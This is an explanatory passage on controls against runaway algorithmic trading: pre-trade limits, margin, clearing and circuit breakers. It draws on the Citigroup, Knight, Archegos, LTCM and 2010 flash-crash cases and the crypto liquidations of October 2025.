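The European Union's requirements are much more detailed. Its technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, RTS 6, has applied since 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires price collars, limits on the value and volume of orders, message limits and a kill switch. Firms must count every order against their limits as soon as they send it. They must also cap the number of times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that cap, the system shuts down until a designated person turns it back on.

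Under the same chapter, a firm may release a blocked order only in exceptional cases, for a specific trade, after the risk department has checked it and a designated person has approved it. Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds. Knight, at its average pace, would have taken on another $12 million of unwanted positions in that time.

The CFTC, the US futures regulator, settled on a more hands-off approach. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have required pre-trade checks and testing and made some trading firms register. Many firms objected most strongly to a requirement to keep their source code available to officials without a subpoena. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three risk principles for futures exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, apply their own pre-trade checks, and report significant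 disruptions. These principles are cheaper to follow and don't expose anyone's code. But an exchange can check only the orders it receives, so it can't tell whether a firm is losing money elsewhere.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London-based brokerage had many of these controls on 2 May 2022, when a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account. The order screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the system created 349 sell orders totalling $444 billion.

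A missing price feed hid the mistake. The trader checked only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the index price. Because the system had no price, it used −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, but most were for soft ones. The soft block on the basket's total value, set at $100 million, could have made the error obvious, but without a price it showed only that the value "cannot be found". The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A second pop-up then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

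| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended sale | Not stated | $58 million |
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on the order screen | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to a VWAP algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold on exchanges | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

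The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value, but they were far too loose. The main one rejected any order above $2 billion. If the intended basket also had 349 orders, they would have averaged about $166,000 each, so the limit was roughly 12,000 times that size. The mistaken orders averaged about $1.3 billion, and most of them got through.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022. The London desk didn't have one. The FCA concluded that the New York block would have cancelled the whole basket. It concluded the same about a second hard block, which rejected any order larger than 95% of a share's average daily volume. Citigroup applied that block to orders that went straight to the market, but not to those that went through its algorithms.

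The execution algorithm limited the damage because it was a VWAP program that spread each order over the rest of the day. In just under 14 minutes it sold only $1.4 billion, or about $100 million a minute. At that pace it would have passed the intended $58 million in about 35 seconds, but it did not detect the error.

A control in the execution system suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump. This was reasonable because a tight threshold stops many legitimate trades in a volatile market. But nobody reviewed the threshold for the next two years, and the control suspended only eight orders during the incident. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more.

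The monitoring teams did little better. The team that monitored internal algorithmic orders had handed its duties to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the mistake. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate them. While prices fell, its staff phoned other desks and checked the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the relevant alerts, and the team sent an e-mail about those eight at 9:31. The trader had already found the error in a risk report and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10.

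Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of what it sold. Within five minutes of the mistaken sale starting, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in the UK, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, this fine was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

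Within two weeks Citigroup had cut its limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit on baskets. The basket limit is still about 70 times the sale the trader intended, so the same sale entered at 60 times its proper size, or about $3.5 billion, could pass it. The limit on single orders wouldn't necessarily stop that sale either, because $3.5 billion spread over 349 orders averages about $10 million each.

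### Do the checks work elsewhere?

Nobody publishes a count of the bad orders that pre-trade checks stop, so the evidence on these checks comes mostly from regulators' reviews and from failures. In 2012, around the time of Knight's collapse, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago reported that two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms they interviewed had had at least one algorithm go out of control. There doesn't seem to be a comparable later figure to show whether the new rules helped.

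The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server that no order could bypass. The weaknesses were mostly in management. At some firms it wasn't clear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a poor grasp of how the controls worked. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator required two firms to attest formally that they would make progress.

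These results are encouraging, but the review relied on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. It doesn't describe any tests with deliberately bad orders. Knight's compliance department had also reviewed the firm's controls on paper and found them good enough. The review covered only ten firms, none of them a large bank like Citigroup.

In May 2022, a mistaken sale by Citigroup set off a flash crash in Nordic markets. The crash led ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, to review pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had these controls, but that their ways of setting and managing them often differed and were "not always robust".

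The briefing's advice closely addresses Citigroup's mistakes. It recommends that traders be unable to get around a hard block, whether by changing its settings or by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. To dismiss a soft block, a trader should have to do something active, such as typing the order again. Retyping would have given Citigroup's trader another chance to notice which box the 58 million was in. The guidance isn't binding, however. Retyping also works less well on a desk that handles many baskets a day, because people who see frequent false alarms learn to get through them quickly.

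### Two Sigma and the numbers inside the model

All of these checks examine orders, but a firm can lose clients' money through orders that look normal. In the earlier example of a $50 million fund, anyone who could secretly raise one forecast by a percentage point could move more than a quarter of the fund. The execution algorithm would send the trades in ordinary sizes at market prices, and every one could pass the gateway's checks.

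In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that employees of Two Sigma, a New York quantitative fund manager, had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the firm's models by March 2019, but that the firm didn't address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments for clients that it wouldn't otherwise have made. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. It repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties (Singh, 2025, *SEC settles charges against US hedge fund over investment model vulnerabilities*).

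In 2025 prosecutors charged a former Two Sigma modeller with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley's summary, the indictment alleges that after Two Sigma discovered the scheme, he made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones.

Rule 15c3-5 wouldn't have helped much. It applies to the broker that sends the orders, not to the fund manager that decides on them. Its access controls are meant to keep unauthorised people out of trading systems, not to stop a modeller, who has a legitimate reason to work on models, from changing a live one alone.

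As with Knight's installation, the basic remedy is to have a second person approve each change. A firm can also keep an approved copy of every parameter, compare it with the live version before trading starts, and refuse to trade if they differ. This comparison works well for parameters that should stay fixed, but many models update their own parameters every day. The firm could cap the daily change at 1%, but a parameter that rose by 1% on each of 250 trading days would end the year twelve times as large.

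ESMA similarly warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm therefore has to compare the live model with the last approved version as well as with yesterday's. It also has to decide how much drift to allow before a person must review the model again, and the rules don't specify a number.

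## Credit limits, margin and clearing as outside caps on capital

A trading firm chooses its own pre-trade limits, and it can set them too high, as Citigroup did, or leave them out, as Knight did. Several other companies lose money if the firm can't pay for its trades, so they also set limits, which a faulty program inside the firm can't change.

### Who can refuse a trade

Suppose a hedge fund uses a computer program to trade $10 million of its investors' money. The fund isn't a member of any exchange, so it trades through a broker. The market access rule requires the broker to keep the fund's orders within a credit limit.

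The fund probably also borrows from a prime broker, a bank or securities firm that lends large traders money and shares, holds their assets and settles their trades. The prime broker can refuse a new loan or ask for more collateral against an existing one. To trade futures, the fund also needs a clearing member, a firm that belongs to the clearing house and guarantees its customers' trades there. If the fund can't pay, the clearing member must, so it caps the fund's positions. The clearing house also collects collateral from each of its members.

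| Who | What it can limit | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Broker giving market access | Orders that would exceed a credit limit | Before each order |
| Prime broker | Loans, borrowed shares and swaps | When a trade starts and whenever it asks for more collateral |
| Clearing member | Futures positions it guarantees | Before orders, if it runs the checks, and at each call for collateral |
| Clearing house | Its members' positions | Daily, and during the day when prices move a lot |
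| Regulator | A broker's positions relative to its liquid capital | At all times in principle, though it relies on the broker's calculations |

The SEC's net capital rule is the main American limit of the last kind. A broker takes its net worth, subtracts assets it can't sell quickly, and subtracts a haircut, which is a percentage of the value of its positions. The remainder must stay above a minimum. For most shares, the basic haircut is 15% of the larger of the broker's total long and short positions, plus 15% of the amount by which the smaller exceeds a quarter of the larger.

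Knight's unwanted positions, $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, would have required a haircut of about $870 million. Its equity, excluding goodwill and other intangibles, was roughly $1.07 billion, so about $200 million would have remained after the haircut. A loss less than half the size of the actual one would have used that up. The calculation is rough because the haircut rule applies to the broker, not the whole group, but it suggests that Knight couldn't have kept the shares and waited for prices to recover.

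Knight was also a broker with direct access to the exchanges, so no other broker checked its orders first. The clearing house and the net capital rule could affect only trades Knight had already made.

### How margin caps a position

Margin sets a simple cap:

largest position = equity ÷ margin rate

With $10 million of equity and a margin rate of 5%, a fund can hold a position of up to $200 million. If the price then moves 5% against a position of that size, the fund loses all $10 million.

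If the clearing house then raises the rate to 8%, the cap falls to $125 million, and the fund must sell $75 million even though it hasn't lost any money and its program's forecast hasn't changed. Clearing houses tend to raise margin when prices become more volatile, so the fund often has to sell when other funds are selling too. If it had held only $100 million, it would need $8 million of margin and wouldn't have to sell, because it has $10 million.

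Losses also shrink the cap. If the price falls 2%, the $200 million position is worth $196 million and the fund's equity drops to $6 million, which at 5% supports a position of only $120 million. Many lenders allow for small losses by setting a lower maintenance rate, and the trader must add cash or sell only if equity falls below it. At a maintenance rate of 4%, the fund can absorb a 1% fall, which leaves it with $8 million of equity against a required $7.92 million. A 2% fall takes it below the minimum. If it then has to get back to 5%, it must add $3.8 million in cash or sell $76 million of its position.

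### Margin calls and default funds

The $10 million in the example is initial margin, the collateral a trader posts when opening a position. It covers losses that could build up before someone can close the position. Variation margin is the payment, usually daily, of gains and losses that have already happened. For futures, the clearing house collects it from traders whose positions lost value and passes it to those whose positions gained, so a loss can't grow unpaid for months.

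Clearing houses can also call for money at short notice. On 28 January 2021, after customers of the broker Robinhood had rushed to buy shares of the retailer GameStop, NSCC asked Robinhood before the market opened for about $3 billion more collateral. Robinhood stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other shares, NSCC reduced the demand, and Robinhood posted about $700 million that morning. The customers' orders were valid, but Robinhood didn't have enough cash to back them until they settled.

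If a member fails to pay, the clearing house closes the member's positions and uses the member's margin to cover the losses. If the margin is not enough, it uses the member's contribution to the default fund, which all members pay into, then usually some of its own capital, and then the other members' contributions. In September 2018, a Norwegian power trader defaulted at Nasdaq's Nordic clearing house with losses €114 million larger than his collateral. The clearing house paid about €7 million, and the other members lost about €107 million.

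These outside limits can stop a program that has passed every check at its own firm. Suppose the hedge fund's gateway allows positions of up to $250 million, a limit set when the margin rate was 4%. The program holds $190 million and sends an order for another $15 million. The gateway lets the order through because $205 million is within its limit. The clearing member rejects it because the margin rate is now 5%, and at that rate the fund's equity supports only $200 million. If the clearing member doesn't check orders in advance, the trade goes ahead and the fund gets a margin call instead.

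### Archegos and its lenders

Lenders can set their caps badly too. Archegos Capital Management, which invested its founder Bill Hwang's money, collapsed in March 2021 and cost Credit Suisse, one of its prime brokers, about $5.5 billion. People picked its shares, but margin works the same way when a machine picks them. The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for the bank's board.

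Archegos mostly used swaps in which the bank pays the client any gain on a share, and the client pays the bank any loss plus a fee. The client gains or loses as if it owned the share, and the bank usually buys the share to protect itself. If the share price falls and the client can't pay, the bank bears the loss.

Until 2019 Archegos posted margin averaging 20% on its swaps with Credit Suisse. It then asked for a lower rate, arguing that another prime broker required less, and the bank cut the standard rate to 7.5%. Each dollar of collateral could now support about $13 of shares instead of $5. The cut made some sense at the time because Archegos's swaps were mostly bets on falling prices and partly offset the shares it held elsewhere in the bank. Within a year Archegos had switched to bets on rising prices, but the bank didn't restore the old rate.

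The margin on the swaps was also static, meaning it was fixed in dollars. If Archegos posted $7.5 million on $100 million of shares and the shares doubled in value, the margin would cover only 3.75% of the position. The PRA noted in its own case against the bank that Archegos's leverage would therefore change over time.

Credit Suisse used dynamic margin for ordinary share purchases. In the report's example, a client with $5,000 buys $25,000 of shares at a 20% margin rate. If the shares fall to $22,000, she has $2,000 left but needs $4,400, so the bank asks her for $2,400. The bank made no such calls on Archegos's swaps, and by September 2020 the average margin on them was 5.9%.

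The bank had limits on what it could lose if Archegos failed. One capped the estimated largest likely loss at $20 million, but by August 2020 the estimate was nearly $530 million. Staff had stopped trusting the estimate because the bank had changed its method for calculating it that January. Another limit capped the loss in a simulated market crash at $250 million, but in July the simulated loss reached $828 million. The business side persuaded the risk department to simulate a milder crash, but Archegos exceeded that limit too.

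In February 2021 Credit Suisse calculated that applying the dynamic margin rules Archegos already accepted for its ordinary share purchases to its swaps would require another $3 billion in margin. The business side objected even to a request for $1 billion, saying this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and got $500 million, largely by converting excess collateral it already held. Between 11 and 19 March the bank returned $2.4 billion to Archegos.

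Competition between lenders probably explains much of this. According to Risk.net's *Credit Suisse held just 10% margin against Archegos book*, Credit Suisse allowed Archegos about ten times leverage, compared with four or five times at Goldman Sachs. A client with several prime brokers can place its next trade with the one that requires the least margin, so a strict lender limits only its own lending to the client, not the client's total borrowing.

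None of Archegos's lenders could see the total of its positions. Credit Suisse had about $21 billion of them in March 2021, and its next-largest client of this kind had $5 billion. On the evening of 25 March, after ViacomCBS and Tencent Music shares fell sharply, Archegos told its prime brokers that it had $120 billion of positions on $9–10 billion of equity. It had run out of cash for margin calls, including more than $2.8 billion that Credit Suisse demanded that morning. It asked the brokers to wait while it sold slowly. They refused, and Credit Suisse began selling the next day. Nomura, a Japanese bank, lost nearly $3 billion, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*.

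The missing total was only part of the problem at Credit Suisse. The lawyers thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank, but they found that staff knew more than enough to act. One analyst had warned in February that other banks probably held the same positions and that higher margins there might force a sale. The bank also had the right to raise margin on three days' notice, but the business side didn't use it for fear of losing the client.

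### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, had shown the same weakness in 1998. It relied heavily on models, and its principals included some of the best-known people in financial economics. Much of its trading consisted of bets that the prices of related assets would converge. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, put its assets at more than $125 billion at the end of August 1998. That was more than 25 times the $4.8 billion of capital it had in January, and about 54 times the $2.3 billion that remained after losses at the end of August.

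LTCM had about 75 counterparties for loans secured on bonds and about 50 for private derivatives. Its futures trades went through clearing firms, which collected initial and variation margin. Its derivatives dealers mostly collected collateral for what LTCM already owed them, but not for what it might owe after the next price move. When the initial margin rate is close to zero, margin puts almost no cap on the size of a fund's positions.

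When Russia defaulted in August 1998, investors rushed into the safest assets, and LTCM lost money at once in many markets that its models had treated as largely unrelated. The Working Group thought that creditors may have believed the fund's own description of its risk, or used models that gave similar answers. A lender's limits on a trading program have the same weakness if the lender and borrower use the same risk model, because any error in the model also affects the limits.

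LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties would together lose between $3 billion and $5 billion if it defaulted. In September 1998 fourteen firms met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and put in $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a later study by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, blamed weak credit controls at banks and brokers for letting LTCM grow so large. It also criticised regulators for watching individual firms and neglecting the links between them. When Archegos collapsed in 2021, its lenders still had no shared view of its positions.

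### Margin calls and falling prices

Lenders that act quickly protect themselves better, but they may force their client to sell at a bad time. In July 2026 this happened to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner built around bets on AI companies. According to Mint's *Saviour or a vulture?*, the fund began selling to try to meet margin calls from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America. On 30 July it sold its leveraged holdings to the hedge fund Citadel. Its assets fell from a peak of $45 billion that month to about $10 billion, though part of that drop is the holdings it sold.

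Citadel bought the shares at a discount of more than 10%, according to Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip*, which draws on Citadel's letter to its investors. On $10 billion of shares, a 10% discount would cost the seller $1 billion. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* compares the case with Archegos and notes that some banks had tightened their limits since then. This time the fund's investors clearly bore the cost of selling quickly.

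Economists worry about a spiral in which falling prices lead to higher margins, which lead to sales that push prices down further. The evidence is mixed. Knab, in *Margin spiral myth*, reports a Federal Reserve study of hedge funds' cleared repo borrowing (short-term loans secured on bonds). The haircuts on those loans stayed flat through March 2020, the 2022 rise in interest rates, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the tariff shock.

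Flat haircuts remove one part of the spiral, the $75 million sale in the example above. A 2% fall in price would still force the fund to make the $76 million sale, because that happens even if the margin rate stays the same. The loans were also backed by government bonds, the collateral that lenders trust most, so haircuts on shares and cryptocurrencies may behave differently.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

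Cryptocurrency exchanges apply margin limits with the least human involvement. Most of their derivatives trading is in perpetual futures, which have no expiry date. The exchange usually also acts as broker and clearing house. When a trader's margin runs too low, a program closes the position (called liquidation), often without giving the trader time to add money. At ten times leverage, a price fall of about 10% uses up the whole margin, as in an example in *Autodeleveraging* (2025).

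Automation is useful here because an exchange whose customers are anonymous and hold their own assets often can't pursue them over unpaid debts, whereas a bank can pursue a client for years. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that such an exchange needs rules that restore its solvency at the moment of a crash.

On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on China, and Bitcoin fell by more than 12%. Over 24 hours, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions belonging to 1.6 million traders, according to data from CoinGlass reported in Global Trade Magazine. The average was about $12,000 per trader, but these amounts are the notional value of the positions, so the traders' own losses were smaller.

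Amberdata's *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* (2025) puts the total at $9.89 billion by 03:00 UTC the next morning, about half of CoinGlass's count. The two firms presumably cover different exchanges and hours, but their figures for the heaviest period are close. Amberdata counts $6.93 billion in the 40 minutes from 20:50 UTC, including $3.2 billion in the minute of 21:15, and CoinGlass counts more than $7 billion in less than an hour.

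Some positions lost money faster than the exchanges could sell them, so the exchanges used auto-deleveraging, in which their software closes profitable traders' positions to cover the losers' unpaid losses. On Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade, auto-deleveraging closed $2.047 billion of positions that day, much of it within about five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Several thinly traded coins lost more than half their value, while bitcoin, ether and solana fell by roughly 10–20%.

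Auto-deleveraging can hurt traders who weren't taking much risk. Suppose a market maker owns $10 million of a coin and has bet against $10 million of it in perpetual futures, so that the two cancel out. If the exchange closes the futures because they are profitable, the market maker still owns the coin while its price is falling. The market maker must then sell the coin or bear the risk, and either way will be slower to buy from anyone else. Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* reports that BitMEX, which has an interest in criticising rival exchanges, argued that this feedback pushed more of the losses onto professional market makers than in earlier crashes.

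It is less clear that forced sales set off many more forced sales. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) estimated from Hyperliquid's records that each dollar of liquidation caused only about 10 to 20 cents of further selling. At 20 cents, the next round would add 4 cents, and so on, for a total of $1.25 including the original dollar. A self-sustaining chain reaction would require each dollar of selling to cause at least another dollar.

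The same records help explain the low figure. After the crash began, 88% of Hyperliquid's forced selling happened within 30 minutes, and the exchange's backstop absorbed 63% of it outside the order book, where it couldn't push prices down directly. On an exchange with a weaker backstop, the chain might have been longer. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint about one exchange, so it doesn't settle the question for crypto, let alone for shares.

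IMF staff see similar risks in AI trading. Abbas, Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* that regulators consider whether margin requirements, circuit breakers and clearing houses could cope with sudden crashes that AI trading might cause.

### What the limits cap

Margin sets an exact limit on the size of a position but only partly limits other people's losses. The fund with $10 million and a $200 million position at 5% margin would lose $24 million if the price dropped 12% before anyone could close the position. Its equity would cover the first $10 million, and its lender or clearing member would lose the other $14 million. At 8% margin, the position would be $125 million and the loss $15 million, of which the lender or clearing member would bear $5 million. The fund's investors would lose everything in both cases.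 An account without margin, such as one a saver might hand to an AI agent, normally can't end up in debt, but it can still lose all its money.

A program can also lose a lot of money without holding a position for long. Suppose a fault makes the fund's program repeatedly buy as many shares as 5% margin allows and sell them a few seconds later. With a $10 share and a two-cent spread, each round trip costs 0.2% of the position, which at 20 times leverage is 4% of the fund's equity. After 25 round trips the fund has lost 64% of its money. Every position is within the cap at the time, and each loss makes the next position smaller, so no lender has a reason to intervene.

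Margin is also not set according to what other traders lose. A fund that overpaid for shares on the morning of Knight's failure had no claim on anyone's collateral, because Knight honoured its trades.

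## How separate algorithms can crash a market together

Credit limits and margin requirements apply to each trader separately, so they don't limit what happens when many programs, each within its own limits, react to one another's trades. The same fall in price can come from someone selling on bad news or from a program working through a large order. A program that sells whenever prices fall will sell in both cases, which lowers the price further, and other programs may react to that.

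### Sensible rules that add up to a crash

Suppose $100 million of selling lowers share prices by 1%, and three groups sell after every 1% fall. Savers sell $20 million through stop-loss orders, which turn into market orders once the price drops to a set level. Funds that cut their positions when volatility rises sell $30 million. Market makers that have reached their inventory limits sell $25 million.

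If only one of these groups existed, an initial sale of $100 million would lead to at most $143 million in total sales. With all three, each $100 million of selling causes another $75 million, so total sales reach $400 million and prices fall by 4%.

If market makers also halve the number of shares they quote, $50 million of selling is enough to lower prices by 1%, and each $100 million of selling causes another $150 million. Every round of selling is then larger than the last, and prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or someone halts trading. Garcia Seuma estimates that the forced sales on Hyperliquid in October 2025 stayed well short of this point.

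In this example, every program works as its designers intended. A firm that tested its program on past prices wouldn't find the problem, because past prices don't react to the program's orders. The same thing can happen more slowly among funds with similar holdings, as it did to some quantitative share funds in August 2007.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company that the press identified as Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts to hedge shares it owned. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index, and these were worth $4.1 billion in total. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC reconstructed what followed in a joint report that September.

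The company used a percentage-of-volume algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, in which the company combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, had taken more than five hours.

Tying sales to volume usually makes sense because heavy trading tends to mean many people are willing to buy. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders add another 10,000 to that minute's volume by trading with each other, it sells 1,800, even though nobody wants to own more contracts than before.

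High-frequency traders (HFTs) and other intermediaries bought many of the fund's first contracts, then began selling to reduce their holdings. Arbitrage programs also bought futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, HFTs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. Because the fund's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, those 27,000 contracts alone would have added about 2,400 to its sales in the following minute.

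By 2:45:28, buyers had withdrawn so many orders that bids remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. At its average pace until then, the fund's algorithm alone would have used them up in 23 seconds. In the last half-second or so, the price fell 12.75 index points, more than 1%, on sales of about 1,100 contracts. Stop orders for about 400 contracts caused the final six points of that fall in five milliseconds.

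That set off an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but no trades could happen until a short auction reopened the market. The pause interrupted the chain of stop orders and gave buyers time to return. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Some firms' programs had automatically stopped quoting after the large price moves so that staff could check for faulty data. In some shares, almost the only bids left were "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote and did not expect to trade at. If a saver owned a $40 share with a stop-loss order at $36, her broker would sell at the best bid once the price touched $36, even if that bid was one cent. Shares in Accenture,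 a large consulting firm, did trade at a cent, and a few other companies' shares traded at about $100,000.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Exchanges cancelled these trades, using the 60% cutoff that the SEC described to Congress. If the saver's share had been worth $40 at 2:40, exchanges would have cancelled a sale at $16, but a sale at $17 would have stood and cost her $23. If a dealer had bought the share at $15 and resold it at $30, exchanges would have cancelled only the purchase, and the dealer would still have owed the buyer a share. Replacing it at $40 would have cost the dealer $10 more than the sale brought in. The risk of such losses gives dealers a good reason not to buy in the next crash.

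At its lowest point the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down 1,010 points on the day, or about 9%, according to CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange. Most prices had recovered by 3:08, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

### The dispute over the cause

SEC and CFTC staff treated the fund's sale as the trigger. Waddell & Reed said its trades were only about 1% of the day's volume and hadn't disrupted the market (FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*). Several market participants quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading* also doubted that the sale caused the crash.

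The fund's role is better measured by how much it sold while prices were falling than by the day's volume. In those 13 minutes, investors building up short positions sold about 80,000 contracts net, and investors building up long positions bought about 50,000 net. The fund accounted for roughly 35,000 of the sales. Without it, buying and selling would have been close to balanced, although some buyers probably came in only because the price had dropped.

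The timing also supports the doubters. After the pause, the algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, and the price rose as it sold. The sale can therefore explain the crash only together with the shortage of buyers.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each account, to examine the role of fast traders. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour and classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made up 34% of volume on the three earlier days and 29% on 6 May. Since total volume more than doubled, they traded more contracts on the day of the crash than on the earlier days.

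The relationship between HFTs' holdings and prices didn't change when prices fell. Their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers' position never exceeded 1,500, while the fund was selling 75,000. Firms that always keep small positions couldn't absorb an order of that size. Most of what they couldn't absorb went to traders who were probably selling shares against the futures they bought.

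This evidence shows that HFTs didn't start the crash, but they may have made it worse. On ordinary days they tended to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved. When few bids are left, the same behaviour pushes prices much further. Shortly before the pause, HFTs sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped sharply.

The data also leave out orders that never traded, so Kirilenko and colleagues couldn't see who withdrew bids. Their study isn't fully independent of the official report either, because the report used an early draft of the study.

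Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may also have broken down, which would have cut the futures market off from buyers elsewhere. In 2015 US prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with spoofing, or placing orders he meant to cancel, on the day of the crash and on other days. These explanations are compatible, since each involves more selling or fewer buyers in a market already short of buyers.

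### Price bands and market-wide halts

The US already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but they didn't halt trading on 6 May because the Dow fell about 9% and the first threshold was 10%. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m.

Two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chair discussed with Congress a limit on how far a single share's price could move before trading in it paused. Exchanges began pausing trading in some shares that June. The SEC approved a ban on stub quotes in November, and a system called limit up-limit down began replacing the first pauses in 2013.

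Under the new system, a share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is 5% either way for most of the day, so a share averaging $40 can trade between $38 and $42. If the lowest offer drops to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. The band is 10% for most smaller companies and wider for very cheap shares. A stop-loss order can therefore no longer sell a share for a cent when it was trading at $40 a minute earlier.

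The bands move with the price, so they stop sudden drops but not steady ones. A share that fell 3% every five minutes would lose about 30% in an hour without touching its band.

The revised market-wide breakers use the S&P 500 and compare it with the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
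| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Evidence on how well these rules work is mixed. On 24 August 2015, when share prices plunged at the open, the bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Market makers struggled to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading, and some funds traded far below the value of what they owned. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on Nasdaq helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and spreads were higher afterwards.

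A halt may also speed up the fall that leads to it, because investors who fear being unable to sell try to sell before it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a model from *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, the prospect of a halt makes prices more volatile near the threshold and a halt more likely.

In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the system that night. Once trading reopened after the first halt, investors had a reason to sell quickly, because a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. But they also had other reasons to sell, since China's currency was weakening and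 a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

The US thresholds are further apart. In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, triggering a trading halt each time, but it never reached the next threshold of 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But those days are a weak test of the magnet effect, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the open.

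### Do AI traders herd?

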